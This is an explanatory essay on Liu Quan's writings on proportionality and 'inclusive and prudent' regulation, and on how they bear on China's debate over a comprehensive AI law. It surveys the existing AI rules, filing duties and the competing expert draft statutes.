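# Liu Quan's proposals for a comprehensive Chinese artificial intelligence law

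## Who is Liu Quan, and what rules does China already have for AI?

Liu Quan (刘权) is a Chinese legal scholar at the law school of the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing. He specializes in administrative law, which governs what state agencies may do to people and firms, and most of his work is about how far regulators should go and when they should hold back. This matters for artificial intelligence because China has no single statute on AI. Its regulators use three general statutes on networks and data, plus a growing number of agency rules that mostly cover one kind of service each. Chinese scholars have been debating whether to add a comprehensive national statute for AI in general, and some of them have published expert drafts (专家建议稿), which are complete model statutes without official force.

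Liu's main writings relate to this debate indirectly. They deal with the limits of state power and the regulation of new industries, and cover AI as one of several such industries.

### Liu's post and writings

Liu, who holds a doctorate in law, was a lecturer at the school in 2017. By the summer of 2022 he was an associate professor there and had a grant from Beijing's social science fund for a project on the legal conditions for business in the digital economy. Readers can easily confuse him with another Liu Quan, who writes on cybersecurity and blockchain at the CCID research institute.

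Three of his works concern the proportionality principle (比例原则), the public-law test that a state measure must serve its aim, restrict no more than needed, and do no more harm than good. Liu (2017), *均衡性原则的具体化* ("Making the balancing principle concrete", in *The Jurist*), addressed the last step of the test, weighing harm against benefit. He thought this step invited abuse because decision-makers can count interests carelessly and reason backwards from the result they want, and he proposed using cost-benefit analysis to constrain it. He returned to the idea in 2021 in *比例原则的精确化及其限度* ("Making proportionality precise, and the limits of doing so", in *Studies in Law and Business*). Tsinghua University Press published his book *比例原则* (*The Principle of Proportionality*) in 2022.

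The fourth work, Liu (2022), is the most closely related to AI. *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* ("The rule-of-law logic of inclusive and prudent regulation in the digital economy", in the *Chinese Journal of Law*) examines inclusive and prudent regulation (包容审慎监管), the Chinese policy of leaving new industries room to develop while guarding against serious harm. Liu argues that the policy suits an unpredictable economy but gives agencies so much discretion that the law has to constrain how they use it.

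Liu objects to the older command-and-control style of regulation, in which an agency issues orders and punishes whoever breaks them. In the digital economy, the rules tend to arrive late or fit badly. Existing traffic rules, for example, were hard to apply to self-driving cars. Agencies may stifle a new business if they apply old rules to it, but they may be blamed if they leave it alone and something goes badly wrong. So they rush out documents, often with defects in procedure or content, and treat symptoms as they appear. Their heavy use of licences also keeps newcomers out.

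Not every breach of an old rule does much harm. Liu gives the example of Chen Chao, a driver in the city of Jinan. The local transport office fined him 20,000 yuan for carrying passengers through a ride-hailing app. The appeal court agreed that Chen had run an unlicensed taxi but cancelled the penalty, reasoning that courts should also consider how the public feels about something new when judging its harm. Liu thinks the harm was small and a heavy penalty would have been disproportionate.

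Liu writes little about AI itself in the article. He lists it among the technologies that create new kinds of business, and the AI application he examines most closely is facial recognition, which China adopted early and widely. Lawmakers elsewhere regulated it sooner. The European Union's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, strictly protects facial data as biometric data, and San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using the technology in 2019. China's Supreme People's Court issued the country's first judicial interpretation on the subject in July 2021, and a month later the legislature passed a statute that treats facial data as sensitive. Liu points out that companies and agencies already held a great deal of facial data by then. He leaves open whether regulators had been too lenient and whether they should now tighten the rules further.

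None of the four works is about an AI law, so readers have to infer Liu's view of one from his account of new industries in general.

### How Chinese legal norms rank

How much lawmakers and regulators can do with a Chinese legal text depends on its rank. Statutes (法律), passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, rank below the constitution. Administrative regulations (行政法规), issued by the State Council, the central government, come next. Ministries and agencies then issue departmental rules (部门规章) within their own fields. On AI, the leading issuer is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and generative AI. Normative documents (规范性文件), such as notices and guidelines, rank lower still. Policy papers are outside the ranking. One example is the 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which laid out the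 country's strategic goals for AI (Ding 2025, *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*).

This ordering limits what ministries can do on their own. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry cannot add to anyone's duties without a basis in a statute or an act of the State Council. Ministries also cannot create new licences by rule. Where no statute or State Council regulation covers a matter, the only penalties a departmental rule can set are a warning, public criticism or a fine. Since 2021 the State Council has ordinarily capped that fine at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where an offence has harmed life, health or financial security. These sums are trivial for a large technology company. By comparison, the Personal Information Protection Law, which is a statute, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a year's turnover. Courts must apply statutes and State Council regulations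 but only "refer to" departmental rules, which leaves judges room to disregard a rule that exceeds the ministry's powers.

The principle of "inclusive and prudent" regulation, which Liu studies, shows how an idea moves up this order. By Liu's account, a State Council work plan of May 2016 told agencies to observe new internet businesses first and regulate them strictly only where the potential risk was large. The full phrase "inclusive and prudent" appeared in a government opinion in January 2017, and a series of policy papers repeated it. Article 55 of the Regulation on Optimising the Business Environment, a State Council regulation in force since January 2020, then made it a legal requirement. The departmental rule on online trading adopted it in 2021, and provinces such as Guizhou and Zhejiang included it in local regulations on big data and the digital economy. Liu worries that the term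 remained vague throughout, so regulators may treat the same kind of offence quite differently.

### The statutes and rules on AI

The first three entries in the table are statutes. The others are the work of ministries and agencies.

| Instrument | In force | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law (网络安全法) | June 2017; AI article since January 2026 | Security of networks and the duties of those who run them |
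| Data Security Law (数据安全法) | September 2021 | Data of all kinds, with heavier duties for more important data |
| Personal Information Protection Law (个人信息保护法) | November 2021 | Use of personal data, including automated decisions about people |
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms (算法推荐管理规定) | March 2022 | Feeds, search rankings, dispatch systems and the like |
| Provisions on deep synthesis (深度合成管理规定) | January 2023 | Synthetic text, voices, music, images and virtual people |
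| Interim measures on generative AI (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法) | August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public in China |
| Measures on facial recognition (人脸识别技术应用安全管理办法) | June 2025 | Use of the technology to process face data |
| Measures on content labelling (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法) | September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels on AI-made content |
| Measures on human-like interactive services (拟人化互动服务办法) | Issued in 2026 | AI companions and similar chatbots |

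The Standing Committee added an article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law when it revised the law in October 2025. Under it, the state supports basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article places no specific duty on any company. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law is stricter. It requires anyone who makes automated decisions about people to keep those decisions transparent and fair, and it forbids unreasonable differences in price. It also lets people refuse a decision made solely by a machine if it seriously affects them.

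China has little AI regulation at the level between statutes and agency rules. The State Council's Regulation on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025, has an article that requires generative AI providers to protect the security of their training data.

Most of companies' AI-specific duties come from agency rules. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's guide to the field, date the start of the system to the algorithm provisions of 2022. These cover systems that generate, personalise, rank or filter content or dispatch work, including those used in short-video feeds, search engines and online shops. A provider must explain the basic logic of its recommendations and let users turn off personalised ones. It may not use a customer's tastes or buying habits to charge unreasonably different prices, and it must provide special modes for minors and the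 elderly. If its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, it must also carry out a safety assessment and register its algorithm with the cyberspace regulator, a process called algorithm filing (算法备案). Xie and colleagues explain that the deep synthesis provisions extended the filing duty to firms that supply the technology behind such a service.

China's approach changed most sharply on generative AI. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the CAC published draft measures that covered both the development of models and the services built on them. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance point between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"), describes the draft as heavily weighted towards control. In July the CAC and six other bodies, among them the planning commission and the ministries of education, science and industry, jointly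 issued a version much more favourable to innovation. Generated content had to be true and accurate under the draft, whereas the final text calls for providers to take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable. The final text also excludes models that a company or laboratory does not offer to the public. Article 3 commits the state to "inclusive and prudent" supervision of generative AI, by category and grade. Liu had analysed this policy a year earlier for the digital economy at large, and it now became an express principle for generative AI, though nothing in the wording connects it to his article.

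Four agencies issued the labelling measures by notice in March 2025, so the measures are a normative document and rank one level below the rules they supplement. They require labels that people can see or hear, and labels in the file's metadata that software can read.

China's newest AI rules cover AI companions, which *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes as chatbots built on large language models specifically for personal and emotionally intense conversation, and which users can customise down to intimate traits. The CAC's draft measures, released for comment in December 2025, addressed behaviour that no earlier rule had covered. They would have required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over any conversation in which a user spoke openly of suicide. The final measures followed in 2026. Xie and colleagues consider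 the regulatory system to have basically taken shape at that point.

Some industries also have their own AI rules. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, studied self-driving cars and AI in finance and found a pattern of local experiments that later grew into national standards. They use the plural in their title because they see China's AI law as a mix of scattered legislation, technical standards and sector frameworks.

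### The gap a comprehensive law would fill

Opinions differ on whether that mix is good enough. A company lawyer can reasonably call the system nearly complete, since most consumer services now have a rule to comply with, but many academics consider the same rules a patchwork. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues that the scattered norms lack a common purpose, which leaves some matters unregulated and others regulated twice. Wang wants a dedicated AI law with trustworthiness as its aim. *中国人工智能治理体系构建的需求、经验与路径* ("Needs, experiences and pathways for building China's AI governance system") similarly describes fragmented institutions that respond too slowly.

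The texts of the rules support much of this. The rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI all cover services provided to users, mostly online. A bank that builds a model for its own staff, or a factory that puts one in a robot, largely falls outside them and is subject to the general statutes and the rules of its own sector. The CAC's rules also rank too low in the legal hierarchy to create a licence for high-risk systems, to fine a large developer on the scale of the data statutes, or to change the basic law on who pays when an AI system injures someone. Those steps need a higher authority, and changing liability law needs a statute.

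By 2024, support for a comprehensive AI law had become the mainstream view among Chinese legal scholars, but its aims, structure and particular rules were still in serious dispute, according to the editors who introduced the symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *人工智能法*. The Communist Party leadership has also called for stronger law-based governance of science and technology in its recommendations for the 2026–30 plan, Cao (2026) reported in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*.

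*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, criticizes calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation. It argues that the people making them lump together risks from different stages of the technology, levels of capability and uses. A law based on a list of fears could be poorly suited to what AI systems can actually do.

Liu's 2022 article contains support for both camps. Liu wrote that the point of the rule of law is to provide certainty, and he criticized the hurried documents that agencies issue to protect themselves. Those who want one clear statute make a similar complaint. But he also wanted lawmakers to be cautious, and he thought the authorities should put off writing rules for a new business when nobody can yet tell how it will develop.

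## What principles does he propose, and how does he weigh development against risk?

Liu's four works don't list principles for an AI law, but they do contain the proportionality test and a view of how regulators should treat new businesses that nobody yet understands. A lawmaker could use the test to decide how heavy the duties in an AI law should be, and the view to decide when to impose them.

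### A test with four steps

The proportionality test grew out of German police law. Mei Yang (2020), in *比例原则的适用范围与限度* ("The scope and limits of proportionality"), traces it to an 1802 handbook whose author thought the police should use their powers only when "necessary". Courts developed the rest of the test. In 1882 the Prussian high court held that the Berlin police had gone further than necessary in limiting building heights in part of the city for public welfare. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court heard the case of an applicant who had failed to get permission to open a pharmacy in Bavaria. The authorities argued that a new shop might disrupt the market and endanger the public, but the court found that they had clearly overestimated the danger. Requiring AI developers to hold a licence would raise much the same question, because it too would keep newcomers out to prevent a harm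 that has not happened.

The classic proportionality test has three steps, which Yu Gaizhi (2023) sets out in *比例原则刑法适用的限度* ("The limits of applying proportionality in criminal law"). The first, suitability, requires the measure to help achieve its aim, though Mei notes that it need only help in part. The second, necessity, requires the state to choose the measure that does least harm to people's rights among all those that would achieve the aim. The third, balance, requires the public benefit to exceed the damage.

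None of these steps tests whether the aim itself is acceptable. If a ministry made newcomers register every model in order to shield established AI companies from competition, the requirement would pass the first two steps as long as it was the mildest way of doing that.

In *目的正当性与比例原则的重构* ("Legitimate aim and the reconstruction of proportionality"), Liu proposed in 2014 that the proportionality test should start with the aim. Mei says that Liu, like the scholar Jiang Hongzhen, reasoned that agencies now have considerable rule-making power and choose aims of their own as well as carrying out the legislature's, so a test that takes the aim as given misses part of what they do. Ye Huicheng (2025), in *比例原则的基本观念及其普遍化* ("The conception of proportionality and its universalization"), reports a simpler reason: Liu thought people's rights have no effective protection without a review of the aim.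 Agencies wrote most of China's AI-specific duties, so the argument has some force for those duties.

Mei thinks the extra step is a mistake. Whether an agency may pursue an aim is a question of legality, which other doctrines already cover, such as the rule that agencies may not contradict a statute. Proportionality is about how reasonably an agency uses a power it lawfully has. If judges start with the aim, they may never get to the steps that examine the means, and a strong moral reaction to the aim can bias their view of everything else. In an example Mei borrows from the legal scholars Dai Xin and Zhang Yongjian, a critic of China's social credit measures called the government's aim illegitimate because agencies were jointly punishing people for breaches of public morals. The critic was really objecting to the coercive punishment, since promoting public morals was an ordinary aim.

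Mei also cites Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German constitutional court, who found that hardly any law had ever failed a review of its aim. But Grimm's evidence is about statutes, and Liu's argument was about agencies. A parliament can choose almost any aim that the constitution does not forbid, while a ministry has a much narrower mandate. Mei argues more convincingly that the ordinary rules on legality can be used against a ministry that exceeds its mandate. If so, the dispute is partly about where in a legal review to check the aim, and Mei acknowledges that some Chinese courts already accept review of the aim.

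Zhai Yi and Jin Longjun (2024), in *比例原则目的正当性审查方法新论* ("A new method for reviewing legitimate aim"), blame the dispute on the lack of a proper method. They propose comparing the interests an aim advances with those it restricts, using economic values where possible and free and equal discussion for the rest.

### Putting numbers on the balance

Liu's 2017 article had already combined calculation and discussion in a similar way for the last step of the test. He found two existing ways to make that step concrete. One is mathematical and takes the standpoint of whoever does the weighing. The other treats the weighing as a set of factual questions for the parties to argue over. Liu wanted to include both standpoints. His decision-maker takes the least harmful measure, calculates the ratio of the public benefit it promotes to the damage it causes, and then applies a set of rules to decide whether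 the measure is balanced. He describes this step as essentially an analysis of whether the aim is necessary, which makes sense because even the least harmful measure can do more harm than its aim justifies.

The steps can give different results, as a hypothetical example (not Liu's) shows. Suppose 400 companies provide AI models and a licence costs each 1 million yuan. Rule A requires all 400 to have a licence, while Rule B requires only the 40 riskiest to have one.

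| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies licensed | 400 | 40 |
| Total cost (yuan) | 400 million | 40 million |
| Harm prevented (yuan) | 300 million | 270 million |
| Harm prevented per yuan of cost | 0.75 | 6.75 |

Both rules are suitable because both prevent harm. Rule A also passes a strict necessity test, because that test only compares measures that achieve the aim equally well, and Rule B, though far milder, is slightly less effective. Rule A fails when its costs are weighed against its benefits, because it costs 400 million yuan to prevent 300 million yuan of harm. It costs 360 million yuan more than Rule B but prevents only 30 million yuan more in harm.

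Whether Rule A passes the necessity step depends on how the lawmaker words the aim. If the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible, Rule B is not a real alternative. If it is to prevent most of the harm, Rule B also achieves it, and Rule A fails. An agency that can word its own aim can therefore make the necessity step easy to pass, which is a practical argument for Liu's extra step.

In a 2018 article that Ye discusses at length, Dai and Zhang called proportionality at most an incomplete form of cost-benefit analysis. They would replace it with the Kaldor–Hicks standard, under which a measure is efficient if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Instead of following proportionality's steps, the analyst would put all the good and bad consequences of a measure on one scale and compare the result with the alternatives.

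Cost-benefit analysis has the advantage of comparing alternatives. If a licence cost half as much, Rule A would prevent 300 million yuan of harm for 200 million, and it would pass a simple test of benefit against damage. But it would cost 180 million more than Rule B and prevent only 30 million more in harm. Cost-benefit analysis would lead directly to Rule B, while someone using the proportionality test would have to remember to compare the rules with each other as well as assess each on its own.

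Ye replies that rights are a special kind of reason, which officials cannot simply trade against welfare, and that there may be no common scale for measuring the two. Maximising total welfare can mean sacrificing one person's rights for everyone else's benefit. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can count rights and fairness as part of welfare, but Ye argues that the method is then no longer distinctive. This objection is weak for licence fees, where the cost is money, but much stronger for facial recognition, where most of the damage is to people's privacy.

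Liu's approach falls between the two methods because he keeps the earlier steps and calculates only in the last one. Ye lists his 2021 article among the works that explain how they differ.

Ye disagrees with Liu too, counting him among the scholars who see proportionality mainly as a limit on public power. In Ye's view, this approach treats restricting a right as a means to some other goal. Ye would rebuild the test on the ethical doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a bad side effect if the person intends only the good effect, does not use the bad one to bring it about, and has a weighty enough reason. For example, a doctor may give a pregnant woman life-saving treatment even though it will end the pregnancy. By the same logic, the state could restrict a right only as an unavoidable side effect of serving the public. Ye concludes that the pharmacy ban fails before any weighing,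 because keeping the applicant out was the authorities' chosen means. Ye reaches the opposite conclusion about a 1926 American case, in which the village of Euclid, Ohio, adopted a zoning plan that lowered the value of a company's land, because Ye regards the loss as a by-product of planning.

It is hard to say which side an AI licence would fall on. A licence prevents harm by keeping unlicensed models off the market, which makes it resemble the pharmacy ban, but its defenders could call the burden on developers a by-product of safety checks. Ye accepts that the older version of the test gives the same result in both cases, and that a government's intent is hard to judge, though legislative records can help. The older version seems easier for someone drafting a law to use.

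### When nobody can estimate the harm

The comparison of Rules A and B assumed certain figures, which are rarely available for AI. Suppose one of the 360 less risky companies might cause a disaster costing 10 billion yuan, which a licence would prevent. Licensing those companies costs 360 million and prevents 30 million of ordinary harm, so avoiding the disaster has to be worth the remaining 330 million, which it is if the disaster has a probability of 3.3 percent. At 1 percent, Rule B is the better choice, and at 5 percent Rule A is. If experts cannot tell 1 percent from 5, the ratio cannot show which rule is better, and an official can pick the number that gives the result he wants, which Liu's formula was supposed to prevent.

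In his 2022 article, Liu would deal with uncertainty by delaying the rules, though the policy he studied makes an exception for large potential risks. This approach favors development at first, but less so as the possible harm grows. Waiting also has drawbacks, as China's late rules on facial recognition showed, and a later rule cannot undo a disaster. Delay is therefore better suited to harms that build up slowly and that regulators can still reverse.

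"Inclusive and prudent" regulation also requires regulators capable of both. *包容审慎监管的行政法理与中国实践* ("Inclusive and prudent regulation in administrative-law theory and Chinese practice", 2024) finds several ideas behind the policy: regulators adjust their enforcement to how firms respond, share the work of regulation with others, and treat rules as experiments. This approach needs a fairly mature legal framework and capable agencies. In practice, the article argues, local governments often fail to balance inclusiveness and prudence because the logic of a "developmental state" dominates. Local officials who have to deliver growth presumably have much more reason to be inclusive than to be prudent. The imbalance supports Liu's demand for legal limits on discretion.

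Small, frequent changes to the law are another way to cope with uncertainty. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends them because the wider effects of an innovation may take about ten years to become visible.

Scholars who write directly about an AI law disagree on how to weigh development against risk. Zhang Linghan (2024), in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), wants the law to aim to promote development, with rules that suit the country's stage of development and that lawmakers improve step by step. Zhang suggested in *China Daily* in April 2026 that effective governance may depend less on a grand design than on the capacity to experiment with rules and refine them. The opening piece in the symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues gives safety and development equal weight. Wang Yi rejects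 the choice between them and argues that trust can reconcile efficiency, safety and innovation.

Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation"), would let the balance between development and risk shift over time, but only above a clear minimum level of safety. They warn against treating everything as a security matter, which they think would hurt innovation. A minimum level of safety would fill a gap in the proportionality test, which on its own lets a large enough benefit outweigh almost any harm. Mei sees one exception in rights such as freedom from slavery and torture, which fall outside the test because no public interest can justify restricting them.

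### Sorting AI by risk

Rule B depended on a regulator being able to pick out the 40 riskiest companies. The European Union's AI Act also relies on regulators judging risk, since its duties get heavier as the risk rises. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* ("Tiered governance of AI under the risk-reduction principle", 2024), which is not by Liu, proposes a Chinese version guided by proportionality. A dedicated AI law would sort AI into grades, each with matching duties and liabilities across the whole life cycle. It would also set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies are exempt from certain compliance duties while they develop something new.

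Grading suits the test well because it spares low-risk systems the burdens meant for dangerous ones. Mei describes a precedent from the start of the Covid-19 epidemic in 2020, when local governments graded areas by how serious the outbreak was. They sealed off the worst areas and used milder measures elsewhere, such as traffic controls and a limited return to work. Mei regards this as proportionality in practice. However, AI risk is harder to grade because there is no measure as simple as counting infections.

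*论人工智能立法的基本路径* ("The basic path of AI legislation", 2024) mainly objects that risks are hard to assess and classify, and that a law built on managing them lets some harm happen. In the invented example, if officials chose the 40 companies at random, they could expect to prevent about a tenth of the harm. Rule B would then prevent 30 million yuan of harm at a cost of 40 million, which is no better value than Rule A. But Rule B pays for itself once the chosen companies account for more than 40 million of the 300 million yuan of harm, or about 13 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. Rough grades can therefore be worth having, provided regulators have some idea of the total harm.

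The article instead proposes an AI law with two roles. As a law on science and technology, it would respect researchers' autonomy, build ethics into their work and remove institutional barriers. As a law on applications, it would rely on broad rights and duties, including some new rights, because different settings call for different priorities. Regulators would adjust their approach through sandboxes and delegated legislation. Like the tiered proposal, the article recommends sandboxes, but it rejects that proposal's risk-based approach.

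The essay in *Twenty-First Century* is equally critical of risk-based laws. It proposes that lawmakers ask whether a system's capability (能), its intelligence (智) and the task (事) fit one another.

### How far the test reaches

Besides giving powers to agencies, an AI law could determine who pays when a system injures someone, or make certain uses a crime. Mei would keep proportionality out of civil and criminal law and return it to administrative law. Civil law deals with equals and has its own safeguards, such as good faith and the ban on abusing rights. Criminal law already requires the punishment to fit the crime, and it limits the state more strictly than proportionality does.

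Within administrative law, Mei would extend the test to benefits. An agency providing support should choose the form that best protects the recipient, within what the state can afford. This rule could apply to public funding or computing power for AI developers.

Liu thinks the test belongs in more areas of law, and in 2021 he published an article on proportionality and the abuse of rights under the Civil Code. Zhang Lanlan (2022), in *比例原则的私法适用何以可能?* ("How can proportionality apply in private law?"), defends such uses, arguing that the test doesn't belong only in public law just because courts usually use it there, and finding the same idea in the original German Civil Code. Even so, Zhang Lanlan would apply it mainly to state-made civil rules, and to private arrangements only as a last resort. For criminal law, Jiang Tao (2026), in *比例原则的刑法学再造* ("The reconstruction of proportionality in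 criminal law"), agrees with Mei that scholars cannot simply copy the administrative version. Jiang instead adapts it and includes a review of the aim.

These views are closer than they look when applied to drafting an AI law. Mei accepts that making civil legislation is an exercise of public power, so the test can apply where a new rule would restrict people's rights. On Mei's view, the legislature could therefore use the test when writing liability rules for AI, but Mei would rule out a judge using it later to settle a claim between a developer and an injured user.

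## How would one law fit with the existing rules, and who would enforce it?

In his four works, Liu does not discuss how an AI law should fit with other rules or which agency should enforce it. In his 2022 article, he criticises hurried agency documents, vague terms that let regulators treat similar cases differently, and licences that keep newcomers out. Three groups of scholars have written complete drafts of an AI law that deal with these problems in different ways.

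### A chatbot under today's rules

To see what existing rules a new law would have to fit with, suppose a company trains its own model, opens a chatbot to the public, and shows recommended articles and videos under each answer. Suppose also that regulators think both the chatbot and the recommendations can shape public opinion, so the stricter duties apply to both.

The feed comes under the algorithm provisions. The company must file its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch, along with a self-assessment report. The chatbot comes under the deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures, and both also require an algorithm filing. In practice, the CAC also requires a separate filing for generative AI services before launch. The provincial cyberspace office reviews this filing first and passes it to the CAC. A company that builds its chatbot on a model someone else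 has already filed usually only has to register with the provincial office.

All three sets of rules also require a safety assessment. Under a 2018 procedure, the company may assess itself, but it must send the report to the local cyberspace office and the police. The generative AI filing also needs a safety assessment that includes tests of the model's answers. Because the feed uses personal data to make automated decisions, the Personal Information Protection Law also requires an impact assessment, which the company must keep for at least three years.

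Labels are simpler because the generative AI measures refer to the deep synthesis provisions, and the 2025 labelling measures fill in the details. One set of visible and hidden labels therefore satisfies all three. For its feed, the company must also check other people's content for hidden labels and warn users when it finds them.

| Duty | Source | Authority | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the feed's algorithm | Algorithm provisions | CAC | Much the same company details as the next two filings |
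| File the chatbot's algorithm | Deep synthesis provisions, generative AI measures | CAC | Two rules, one filing |
| File the chatbot as a service | Generative AI measures, as the CAC applies them | Provincial cyberspace office, then CAC | Second filing for the same chatbot |
| Assess safety | All three sets of rules | Cyberspace offices and police | Overlapping questions about one service |
| Assess the impact on personal data | Personal Information Protection Law | CAC and other data authorities, on inspection | Partly repeats the safety assessment |
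| Label AI-made content | Generative AI, deep synthesis and labelling rules | CAC, with the industry, police and broadcasting authorities | Little, as one set of labels is enough |

Most of the repetition is within one agency, the CAC, so moving these forms to a new AI regulator would leave the company no better off. The CAC could merge most of them without a new statute, but it would need the agreement of the ministries that issued the rules with it. The choice of regulator matters more when a bank or hospital offers the chatbot, because financial or health authorities then have their own requirements.

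### General principles or detailed duties

Zhang Linghan wants the AI law to be written like the "general part" (总则) that opens a civil code and sets out rules common to all the books that follow. The law would contain shared principles and basic institutions, while more specific laws and rules handled the details. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei recommend combining general and specific provisions, so that the law applies broadly but still allows for differences between uses.

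Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warned in an interview with *Legal Daily* (2026), *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* ("Give priority to encouraging innovation and supporting development"), that a comprehensive law can end up as empty principles because it tries to cover everything. Rules for each field can be more precise. The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law is already an example of the empty principles that worry him. Still, he would move algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from agency rules to a higher legal level when the time is right.

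Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, wants the law to create two frameworks: one to direct everyone in the industry toward certain values and interests, and another to settle who decides each matter and by what procedure. The second would help the chatbot company more than another statement of principle, since it could determine which office takes the filing and whether one filing is enough.

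The government seems to be planning something close to the general-part model. On 3 November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, said China would speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law. The official also promised separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation") (Caixin, 2026).

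A general part can be long. Zhang Linghan is the first-named drafter of *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), usually called the Scholars' Draft. It has more than ninety articles, many of them quite specific. For instance, before offering any product, a company would have to assess its bias, its effects on the public and on individuals, whether it has had any legally required ethics review, and whether its safeguards match the risk.

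### When two rules apply to the same feed

The Scholars' Draft also overlaps with the existing data statutes. Article 35 repeats the right to refuse a decision made solely by a machine, extends it to organisations, and adds a right to have the decision made again with human participation. Article 34 forbids companies from using AI to analyse a person's habits or interests without consent, unless they need to do so to comply with the law.

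Under the algorithm provisions, the company can personalise the recommended feed as long as users can turn this off. Article 34 would apparently require it to ask them first, which would be a large change. The new requirement would prevail over the provisions because it would be part of a statute.

The Personal Information Protection Law is harder to fit with the AI law because it is also a statute. It allows a company to use personal data without consent in some cases, such as when it needs the data to perform a contract. Under China's Legislation Law, when rules from the same lawmaker conflict, the special rule prevails over the general one and the newer over the older. The AI law would be newer, but it is special if the subject is AI and general if the subject is personal data. If a new general rule conflicts with an old special one and it is unclear which applies, the Standing Committee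 must decide. The drafters could avoid the problem by stating in the AI law which statute governs personal data.

Fines under an AI law could overlap with those under existing statutes, but China's Administrative Penalty Law already forbids fining the same act twice and applies the heavier provision. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a translation of a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft, sets a top fine of 50 million yuan or 4 percent of the previous year's revenue. The data statute allows 5 percent. If a company with revenue of 10 billion yuan violated both, the maximum fine would therefore be the data statute's 500 million yuan rather than the draft's 400 million.

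These rules on conflict wouldn't help with the repeated filings, because the company can meet all the filing requirements at once. The duplication would end only if a provision let one filing replace the others or if the older rules were repealed. The Model Law has a single filing procedure, but it requires companies to carry out safety evaluations and ethics reviews under "relevant national regulations", so the existing assessments would remain.

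### Permits, registration and a test of fit

The Model Law and the Scholars' Draft differ most on whether a company should need permission in advance.

| | Model Law, version 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main regulator | A National AI Office | Existing departments, each in its own field, with a coordinating mechanism |
| Permission in advance | A permit to develop or offer anything on a "negative list" | Only where another statute or a State Council regulation requires a licence |
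| Filing | Everything off the list, within 10 working days of launch | "Critical AI", within 7 working days of the company being told it qualifies |
| Regular checks | An audit at least every two years | A risk assessment at least once a year for critical AI |
| Room for experiment | A regulatory sandbox | A pilot scheme that can reduce liability |

Under a negative list, companies need a permit only if their product is on the list. The National AI Office would draw up the list, considering how important a type of AI is to the economy and society and how much harm an attack or misuse could cause. Applicants would need suitable premises, funding, specialist staff and several internal control systems, and the person in charge would have to be a Chinese citizen. The Office would have 45 days to decide after accepting an application, and could extend this by 10 days. If the company later made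 changes that altered the risk, it would have to apply again.

Liu's objection to heavy use of licences applies to a long negative list, but he might accept a short one limited to large potential dangers. However, the Office that issued the permits would also decide how long the list was. The academics kept the idea in version 2.0, which MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) describes as a negative list combined with record-keeping.

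For anything not on the list, the Model Law closely follows the algorithm provisions, including the ten working days for filing and the public filing number. But every AI provider would have to file, whether or not its service could shape public opinion, so the duty would cover even a small firm selling software that sorts invoices.

The Scholars' Draft is easier on such a firm, which would assess its own product and keep the report for three years. Registration would apply to critical AI, which includes AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size or scale of use. The chatbot company would probably have to register if its model were large and popular.

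Whether it would still have to file its algorithms is less clear. Under Article 53, other AI products need registration where "laws and regulations" require it. In Chinese legal drafting, this phrase normally excludes agency rules, which are the basis for algorithm filing, so Article 53 read strictly would not preserve the filing duty. To keep it, the drafters would have to write it into the law itself, much as Zhi suggests.

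Zhejiang University's draft is the most recent of the three. Red Star News (2026) reports in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* ("Zhejiang University releases its expert draft of an AI law") that the team presented it on 24 September 2026, after visiting more than twenty companies and cutting the draft from 174 articles to 99. Scholars interviewed by Caixin (2026) in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* ("Zhejiang University's proposed AI law is out") said it responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on smaller firms.

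The draft builds on the idea of fit between ability, intelligence and task from the essay in *Twenty-First Century*. Sun Xiaoxia, who directs the university's institute for digital law, told Red Star News that regulators would rate a system's ability to act on four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously. They would also use four levels to rate its "cognitive maturity", which includes accuracy, robustness and the ability to recognise unusual inputs. Tasks would have three levels of impact. Sun's example is medical imaging, where AI can analyse large numbers of scans quickly but may reason poorly about difficult illnesses. A hospital could use such a system for routine cases and leave the difficult ones to doctors.

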